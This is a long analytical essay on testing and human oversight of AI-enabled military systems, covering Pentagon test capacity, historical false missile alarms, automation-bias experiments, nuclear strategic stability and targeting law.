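*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, is the most thorough public review of the problem. It examined how to reach sufficient confidence in systems that contain AI. The study praised the Air Force's 75 years of rigorous testing, with specialist staff, steady funding and dedicated test organisations. But according to Federal News Network, it also found that the service lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI with nearly the same rigour as its other weapons. Much of the existing infrastructure was built for physical weapons. The study stressed that other federal agencies had the same problem.

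*U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023), the official announcement of the study, lists the recommended investments, which include staff, research, digital infrastructure and test processes. These would take years to build, so the 2023 finding is probably still relevant, though it does not measure what the Air Force can do today.

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the directive, it oversees test standards for autonomous weapons and approves test plans for major programmes. In December 2024, it issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

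Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), one of whom worked at the test office, argue that many testing methods from AI research do not suit Pentagon programmes because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. A tester who receives only the finished software cannot search the training data for shortcuts or check whether the test images are near copies of the training images.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said the change would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but the cut left fewer people to judge independently whether those tests were good enough, at a time when learned software was making that judgement harder.

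The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI is also short of staff. In a report of 14 October 2026, congressional auditors at GAO found that the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

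GAO also surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, nobody may notice when new conditions have made the original test results obsolete.

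### Whether existing weapons testing is enough

Supporters of the present system can argue that if a weapon finds the right targets in realistic trials, it matters little whether a network or hand-written rules identified them. Directive 3000.09 already calls for tests under realistic conditions and against active opponents, and commanders remain responsible for using weapons with care and within the law.

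The old methods have not met the 3/n standard for very rare errors either. A fairer test may be to compare a network with the software or people it would replace, which takes far fewer trials. Suppose both process the same launches and disagree on 12, and the network is right on 10 of those. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the network would occur only 1.9% of the time. This is decent evidence that the network is better, though it does not show that either is good enough.

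Delay also carries risk. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons that directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials may issue temporary approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. A unit under drone attack may well be better off with an imperfect defence now than waiting until next year for a thoroughly tested one.

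Critics can reply that weapons testing can rely on few trials because physics connects their results. If a missile flies correctly to 10 and 20 kilometres, engineers have good reason to expect it to reach 15, and they can check their simulations against the flights. They have much less basis for predicting how a network will behave in conditions between or beyond those tested. ConvNeXt was right about 97% of the time on familiar ground and 23% on new ground, although the vehicle types were the same.

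This weakens one of the memo's time-saving rules. Approvers must use test results from other services when commanders face the same threat, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That is sensible for a gun or a net, but for a learned detector, moving from a desert base to a snowy one could be a material change even if the hardware and the drones are identical, and officials would have to recognise it as one. The rule would be safer if officials treated new weights and new surroundings as material changes by default.

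Faster software updates create a similar difficulty. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a new Pentagon instruction that connects operational evaluation with the automated systems that build and deliver software. Automation makes it practical to run regression tests on every update, but it cannot provide images of a missile that nobody has photographed.

The critics have the stronger case for software whose errors must be extremely rare and for software that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. For a tool that only suggests places for an analyst to look, a careful comparison with current practice could be enough. The shortage of independent testers, representative data and numerical standards is a greater weakness in the existing system than its stated principles, which cannot be applied well without them.

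In late 2026 the Pentagon was planning to rely more on evidence from the field. It wanted a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The project's leaders wrote in an October letter that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems to expand and which to cut. The letter gave no starting date for operational testing, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

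Field use tests a system in the conditions that matter and can expose problems that laboratory testers would not think to look for. But miss rates are hard to measure in combat. Troops may discover that a system attacked the wrong vehicle, while a launcher that the software never reported may leave no record. The log will therefore show no misses unless someone later searches the same area by other means.

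## The people who act on the output

Since testing leaves so much uncertain, officials often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Legal arguments about human control also assume that this person can tell when the software is wrong. To do so, the person needs evidence other than the software's answer and enough time to look at it.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take far less. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a military aide in the White House, to report that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's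 Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the false report to a radar that had picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

Software can also reduce the number of people who look for targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes US Army units that used the Pentagon's Maven Smart System to find targets with 20 people, matching the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days.

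### False attacks on NORAD's screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a mass missile attack. A test attack scenario had got into the live warning display. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the warning was false, so they began the procedures for a real attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*.

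Officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, began to doubt the warning within 60 seconds. Both centres received some data straight from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and had detected nothing. The infrared satellites had detected no launches either. Brown wrote that officers conclusively rejected the warning in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

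Newspapers mistakenly reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software for testing the computers had somehow sent its simulated attack to the regular display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Brown told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated the risk of a repeat, but seven months later a different fault produced another false warning of an attack.

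At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, whose screens showed no missiles. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed submarine-launched missiles.

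Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real launch, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The procedures continued anyway, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

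Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format it would use for a real attack, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff could not see what SAC was seeing. On 6 June, they tried to find the fault by running the system in the same configuration, and the error came back. Some bomber crews started their engines again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

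These alarms may explain a well-known story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary. In his account, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, and Gates blamed exercise tapes. But the hour and the figure of 2,200 would fit the June alarm better, since it began early in the morning and involved stray 2s.

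Warning staff had plenty of practice dismissing alarms. Senators Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between command posts from January 1979 to June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America, plus 3,703 routine ones. Only four alarms reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president. This practice probably helped the crews recognise a false alarm. However, the senators noticed some confusion after the crews had dismissed the data, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals.

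### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more launches. Petrov had no fixed time limit, but every second he took left Soviet leaders less time to respond. By his account in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), his instructions required him to rely on the computer, but he reported a malfunction.

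Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alert. He expected the United States to start a war with far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 checks so cleanly that he found it suspicious. Operators in a separate group told him that they had seen no missiles, though their role was only to support the computer. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. That cannot have helped at first, because the radars would not have picked up real missiles until minutes later.

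Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. They call this a guess, but it fits with the Soviet Union's apparent decision the next year to assign another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

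Petrov's decision is a popular argument for keeping people in control, but his own account is less reassuring. He put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50 and learned he was right only after 23 minutes passed without an explosion. He also thought that any of his colleagues, all career soldiers, would have reported an attack. His argument about the number of missiles would have failed if the United States had begun with a small strike.

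### How a network's errors would differ

None of these warnings involved a neural network, and a network's errors might lack some of the clues that exposed them as false. In June 1980 the fault occurred after the analysis, so command posts received contradictory numbers. If a network mistook a sunlit cloud for a missile, the error would occur during the analysis, and every command post would receive the same result. The false track would also tend to look convincing, because the network gives its highest scores to whatever most resembles a launch. The closest precedents are the alarms of 1983 and October 1979, when the sensors recorded something real and the system misidentified it.

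Separate evidence is also valuable when a neural network produces the warning. In 1979 and 1980, officers checked NORAD's conclusion against raw satellite and radar readings, the kind of cross-check that dual phenomenology provides. Because those readings reached them by another route, the officers could dismiss the reported attacks before anyone knew what had failed.

All of these cases were also false alarms, so people had an alert on a screen to question, whereas a missed missile would produce no alert.

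### Two cases in which crews fired

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. This may overstate how far the system had identified the aircraft, but the system's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

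In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents partly to failures in the software that tracked aircraft and distinguished friendly ones from enemy missiles. It describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The crews' established practice of relying on the automatic settings by default made the failures worse.

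| Case | Where the error arose | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Display: test data appeared as a live attack | Rejected the warning within six to eight minutes |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Display: a chip changed numbers in outgoing messages | Rejected it within minutes, after bomber crews had started engines |
| Petrov, 1983 | Machine: satellites probably took reflected sunlight for launches | Reported a malfunction without being sure |
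| Vincennes, 1988 | Human: the crew misjudged an airliner despite correct data | Fired |
| Patriot, 2003 | Machine, then human: software misidentified aircraft and crews relied on it | Fired |

The Patriot accidents of 2003 fit automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. The Vincennes case of 1988 is closer to the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output although it is more reliable than their own judgement. Simply training crews to distrust their equipment might have helped in 2003, but it would have been useless or harmful in 1988.

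These cases became famous because of how they ended, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how often people catch errors. To measure that, they need experiments in which they know the right answer and control the machine's mistakes.

### Experiments with aircraft pictures

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had ten timed rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each, in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

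Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those who had the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

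The curve measures participants' willingness to change an answer, whether or not the change was a mistake. Participants were also very poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice trials with no time limit, when guessing would average 2.5. It is quite reasonable for people who barely beat chance to take advice from a supposedly well-tested source.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. The paper's comparison by type of advice gives lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%, but in both comparisons the cadets switched a little over half as often as the civilians.

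To measure automation bias itself, the team looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Civilians switched to a wrong answer in 9% of 1,592 trials. Judging by its size, that total seems to include rounds in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong half the time, civilians switched to its wrong answer in about 18% of those rounds. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to such errors.

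Military training may explain only part of the gap between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right against 52% for the civilians. In the nine-country survey, people switched to an AI's advice about one percentage point less often for each extra practice answer they got right, which would account for only a small part of the gap. That estimate is probably too low, because practice scores are mostly luck when most people are close to guessing. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common.

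Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is more sensible than trusting any AI regardless of testing. However, the "well-tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, because the researchers had set its accuracy at random. The cadets were responding to a label, and an officer in the field may have only a developer's similar claim to go on.

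Both experiments probably understate how much people rely on software in ordinary use. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, but many military systems show the software's answer from the start. The participants also faced no danger and often received wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

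### The launch among the rejected tracks

Good software makes its mistakes hard for people to find. Suppose a filter receives 1,200 false missile tracks for every real one, the Space Force's ratio. It removes 99% of the false tracks and wrongly rejects 1% of the real ones. For every 100 real launches, the result is as follows:

| Tracks | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 100 | 120,000 | 1 in 1,201 |
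| Shown to the operator | 99 | 1,200 | 1 in 13 |
| Rejected | 1 | 118,800 | 1 in 118,801 |

The filter removes most false tracks from the operator's screen, and an operator who finds one real launch in every 13 tracks will probably pay more attention to them. As a safeguard against errors by software like Northrop Grumman's false-track filter, the operator might also have to check the rejected tracks. At 6,500 potential events a month, the operator would have about 6,400 rejected tracks to check each month and would encounter one wrongly rejected launch every 18 months. If four crews shared the work, each would encounter one about every six years.

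An operator who approved every rejection without looking would be right 99.999% of the time, and the daily results would look the same as a careful operator's. If operators at first catch 80% of the wrongly rejected launches, they and the filter together miss 0.2% of all launches. If boredom reduces their catch rate to 20%, this rises to 0.8%. Their managers would see about one wrongly rejected launch caught per decade instead of five, and might think the filter had improved.

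A better filter can still be worth having even if the operator catches none of its errors. One that wrongly rejects only 0.1% of launches would still miss fewer than the first filter did with attentive operators. It would be a mistake, however, to accept a less reliable filter by counting the operator as a second safeguard.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

NORAD's first remedy was to show people more of the evidence. After June 1980 it installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped sending test messages in the format of a real attack. Hart and Goldwater also report that SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data first.

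GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* blamed the faults on poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers, and in 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring. But Bruce Blair, a nuclear weapons analyst whose work the National Security Archive cites, wrote in the early 1990s that the failures after 1980 had not led to alert measures. This suggests that the extra comparison helped, though the messages and equipment had also changed.

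An operator can check the network's answer against a separate radar reading, but an explanation of the network's confidence may only make the answer more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, write that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

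Planted test cases could keep operators alert and measure how alert they are. If supervisors hid 30 realistic launches a month among the 6,400 rejected tracks, operators would encounter one in about every 215 tracks instead of one in 118,801. After ten months they would have 300 results, enough for a useful estimate of how many launches the operators catch. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Neither of the aircraft experiments tested this remedy, and operators may learn to recognise the planted cases.

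Planted cases would be dangerous on a live attack warning system. The alarm of November 1979 began with test data on an operational screen, and Brown's remedy was to warn everyone concerned before any such test. But a test of vigilance only works if operators do not know when it is coming, so supervisors could run it on a separate copy of the rejected tracks, with no connection to the command posts.

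A slower default means that nothing serious happens until a person has confirmed the warning. It works best when officials separate reversible steps from irreversible ones. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and the crews could shut the engines down. But even a reversible step that is normally safe may be unsafe in a crisis. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might respond with one of their own. A US defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

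Under a slower default, a Patriot crew would hold fire unless someone confirmed the target. That would protect friendly aircraft, but if the object were a missile, the crew could be killed while waiting. The benefit therefore depends on how often the software is wrong in the conditions that crew faces.

Training is the remedy with the most direct military evidence, though that evidence is thin. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and its limits, and they did better than civilians, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the teaching caused the difference. A stronger test would randomly assign some soldiers to the training and measure how often each group followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. It would need to run for hours, with advice that is rarely wrong, because ten short rounds cannot reproduce the boredom of a night shift.

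## How analysts have assessed the risks

A warning crew's ability to catch mistakes matters most when a mistake could start a nuclear war. Analysts have argued about this risk for decades, though much of their writing concerns computers in general rather than neural networks. They disagree about whether automation makes a false warning more or less dangerous, and whether software could find the missiles that states rely on hiding. For conventional weapons, the main dispute is over whom the law allows an army to attack based on a classifier's output, and who is legally responsible if the classifier is wrong.

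The arguments about nuclear risk share the idea of strategic stability. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three kinds. First-strike stability exists when no state can launch a surprise attack without fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability exists when leaders can get through a confrontation without escalating it. Arms race stability exists when neither side can exploit a gap in capabilities. These goals conflict, because a threat of large, automatic retaliation deters a surprise attack but could be disastrous in a tense crisis.

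### Faster warning and the time to decide

The argument against automated warning runs as follows:

1. Automation allows a state to detect an attack and order retaliation before the enemy's warheads land.
2. A state that fears losing its missiles on the ground will plan to do this.
3. Such a plan leaves people only minutes to discover that a warning is false.
4. Nobody can test the whole system under a real attack, so some faults will stay hidden until a crisis.

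The conclusion is that a false alarm becomes more likely to cause a launch.

*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) gave a detailed early version of this argument. Borning mainly argued against launch-on-warning, in which a state fires its missiles on sensor evidence alone, before any warhead has exploded. The policy was controversial, but American generals told Congress that it was an option. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that US forces were in practice set up for it.

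A simple sum shows why better software could make this policy more tempting:

time to decide = flight time − time to detect and confirm − time to send orders and launch

According to Borning, a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and American radars take up to 15 minutes to detect it. Suppose, using invented figures, that satellites report the launch after 2 minutes and that a retaliatory launch takes 8. Leaders who wait for radar then have 30 − 15 − 8 = 7 minutes to decide, while those who act on the satellites alone have 20. A network that classifies a track one minute sooner adds one minute. If leaders trust the network so much that they stop waiting for radar, they gain 13 minutes but lose dual phenomenology, the confirmation of an attack by two different kinds of sensor.

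In 1979, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed giving up the radar check, though his plan didn't involve a neural network. If American submarines became vulnerable, signals from several infrared satellites would be enough to trigger the launch of about 50 missiles. These would fly unarmed until they received a coded command. Garwin calculated that random signals were extremely unlikely to imitate the launch code. Borning accepted the calculation but objected that it ignored everything else that might go wrong. Soviet officers could also have seen 50 missiles approaching and retaliated.

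Borning draws on past incidents and general experience with large programs. On 5 October 1960 the warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Nobody had thought of the moon when specifying how the system should behave. A trained network has no such specification, but similar cases can be left out of its training data just as easily.

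On one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, US commanders in Europe received reports of unknown jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on an exercise. The errors were separate, but each report made the others more believable. Software that merges reports into a single score could make the same mistake if it treated them as independent evidence of an attack.

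People corrected these errors, but Borning considered computer faults during a crisis more dangerous than isolated ones, because officers would be less willing to dismiss a warning and each side's alert could set off the other's. A state would probably turn on launch-on-warning only in a crisis, so it would start relying on a doubtful system when it most needed caution.

Historical analogy has a weakness, since every known case ended without a nuclear war. The record is also incomplete. Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed, even though Petrov's false alarm had happened more than three years earlier.

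The opposing argument is that neural networks could reduce false alarms. Many false alarms have familiar causes, such as sunlight on clouds, which a network could learn to reject if it had enough examples. Commanders would then receive fewer false warnings and get real ones sooner, so leaders would face fewer dangerous decisions and have more time for each. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a study for the Swedish institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) list faster and more reliable warning first among the stabilising uses of AI. Geist and Lohn add that an AI adviser could reduce human error, provided someone had shown it to be effective.

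Both studies drew on existing literature and expert workshops, and neither measured how well a detector works. The trial of false-track software for SBIRS is closer to technical evidence, but it covered single tracks, not warnings of a nuclear attack.

The two arguments are about different parts of the same risk. Let λ be the number of convincing false attack warnings per year and q the chance that people fail to stop one before it leads to a launch. If the warnings are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in T years is

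1 − e^(−λqT).

Supporters of automation expect it to reduce λ, the rate of convincing false warnings, while critics expect it to raise q, the chance that people fail to stop one. In an invented case, one such warning occurs every two years and q is 0.1%, so the risk that people fail to stop at least one over 50 years is 2.5%. If a network prevents 80% of these warnings and q stays the same, the risk falls to 0.5%. But if people have less time and trust the system more, so that q rises to 1%, the risk is 4.9%, almost twice the original figure. The network reduces the risk only if q rises less than fivefold. Nobody has measured q for a nuclear warning, and the experiments with aircraft pictures were too unlike a warning centre to provide an estimate.

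War games can at least show how q might rise. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game concerned conventional forces in Asia, and a single game can show how escalation might happen but not how often it would.

The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* argues that nuclear command should rule out "unassurable technologies like AI" and use as little software as possible. It bases this on experience in building safe systems, where only the most basic security measures, such as disconnecting critical computers from networks, have worked very well. The argument is persuasive for the equipment that sends launch orders, which needs no pattern recognition. It is less convincing for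 sorting missile tracks, because the existing software already produces many false alarms that operators have to deal with.

Borning's article also describes a remedy that does not require better sensors, Blair's proposed policy of "no immediate second use". Under this policy, a country would not retaliate for 24 hours after an attack, so its leaders would have no reason to act on a warning within minutes. This removes the second premise of the argument against automated warning. The policy depends on leaders and communications surviving the attack, and Borning doubted that anyone could establish in advance that they would survive.

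### Searching for hidden missiles

The argument about mobile missiles also has four steps:

1. A state deters a nuclear attack only if enough of its weapons would survive one.
2. Accurate missiles can now destroy silos at known positions, so survival depends more on hiding.
3. Learned search could find hidden launchers in more images than people can examine.
4. A state that expects to lose its weapons has reason to fire them early, and its opponent has more to gain by striking first.

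The conclusion is that better search makes war more likely in a crisis, even if neither side wants one.

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue for the first half of this chain. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. In an abstract for a talk with the same title, Lieber explains that states have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening and concealing them, but that accurate weapons have undercut hardening and remote sensing has undercut concealment.

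The effect of accuracy is easy to calculate. A common approximation for the chance that one warhead destroys a hardened target is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target, and CEP (circular error probable) is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. Borning gives a CEP of 1,300 metres for the old American Titan II missile and 280 metres for the Minuteman III. With an illustrative R of 300 metres, a warhead's chance of destroying its target rises from 4% for the Titan II to 55% for the Minuteman III. At a CEP of 100 metres, it is 99.8%. These gains don't depend on recognition software, because a silo's position is already known.

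Neural networks therefore matter mainly to the claim about concealment. Lieber and Press support their case with models and other evidence, but the general argument is older than modern recognition software. Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88* that they had questioned established beliefs about deterrence more than ten years earlier, in an article called "The End of MAD?". MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

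How good the search would have to be depends on the number of launchers. If an attacker has probability p of finding and destroying each one, and the results are independent, the chance of destroying all N is p^N.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | No survivors out of 20 | No survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

A detection rate that looks excellent in a published test can thus be far too low for a disarming strike, especially against a large arsenal. The attacker must also destroy each launcher after finding it, and false alarms add to the number of places to strike. With 20 launchers, a detection rate of 95% and a precision of 10%, the software would flag about 190 locations, of which only 19 would hold a launcher.

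The launchers' chances of survival may not be independent, since one camouflage method could save them all and one intelligence success, such as breaking codes, could expose them all.

An attacker with a 36% chance of destroying all 20 launchers has a 64% chance of suffering nuclear retaliation, but those odds can still frighten the defender, which faces a better than one-in-three chance of losing its whole deterrent. This helps explain why Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works.

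Their main example is Russia, which once expected mobile missiles to protect its deterrent. They write that fear of American technology seems to have led Russia to invest again in large missiles in silos. Silos are vulnerable to attack, so Russia would have to launch these missiles while an American attack was under way. They base this on their reading of Russian weapons programmes and debates in the Russian military press. The example is reasonable evidence that fear of being tracked can affect policy, but weak evidence that American software could track mobile missiles.

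Their other evidence comes from three workshops held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. At the second, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A more technical group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed, arguing that opponents could deceive nearly any learned system. With so few participants, this is only a record of informed opinion.

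One reply to the argument from mobile missiles is that hiding improves along with searching. A state can build decoys, move its launchers unpredictably, keep them under cover and learn what fools the software. If these measures cost less than the search, enough weapons will survive to deter an attack. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other, but this framework does not guarantee that the two will stay level. MacDonald's simulations, in which cheap countermeasures defeated large satellite fleets, support this reply more directly. The tests of altered radar images also support it, though researchers altered those images digitally.

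There is a similar dispute about missile submarines. Boulanin and colleagues report a common fear that swarms of cheap underwater drones could make the submarines easy to find. Naval experts are reportedly very sceptical, because the drones would be hard to position usefully across an ocean and because water muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need. Better recognition software could not make up for signals that never reach the sensors.

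Trying to keep launchers from being found can make a crisis worse. Sending them out of their garrisons makes them harder to destroy, but it may look like preparation for an attack. Participants in RAND's third workshop suggested defeating automated search by attacking its sensors and communications, but an opponent that suddenly lost satellites might think a war had started.

The reply is weakest for small arsenals, since a state with 20 launchers and few roads has much less room for error than Russia or China. Geist and Lohn observe that the United States wants to be able to find a minor nuclear power's launchers, while Russia and China fear the same technology could later threaten their own.

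Analysts also reach opposite policy conclusions from similar premises. Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. Geist and Lohn see the pursuit of a counterforce ability as itself a source of danger. Evidence about software cannot settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on whether an opponent who feels vulnerable becomes more cautious or more likely to shoot first.

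SIPRI's later work focuses more on AI outside the nuclear forces. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examine how AI in conventional military systems could affect the risk of nuclear war. The paper is a policy analysis and does not test such systems. The technical evidence favors missiles being able to stay hidden, at least in large and well-run forces. But a government that suspects its opponent of having secret capabilities may take little reassurance from that evidence.

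Boulanin and colleagues suggest that machine learning on satellite images could also help more countries and organisations to check compliance with arms control treaties. This use faces the same difficulties as military use, including scarce training data and deliberate deception. But errors are much easier to tolerate than in targeting, because an inspector can take weeks over a suspicious image and ask for an explanation.

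### Lawful targets and the limits of an image

Armies already use recognition software in conventional war, where the main legal rules predate it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to do everything feasible to verify their targets. It prohibits attacks if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

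Under the protocol, an object can be a military target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Recognition software helps most with nature, since a T-72 is a military vehicle wherever it stands. A civilian lorry may become a target when it carries ammunition and stop being one after the crew unloads it, although it looks the same from above. Correctly identifying it as a lorry therefore does not establish whether it is a military target.

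People are even harder to classify because their legal protection can change. Civilians lose it only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A network may recognise a rifle, but a civilian guard or a farmer may carry one too. The proportionality rule also requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. Software might count the people near a target, but an image doesn't show the military value of destroying it.

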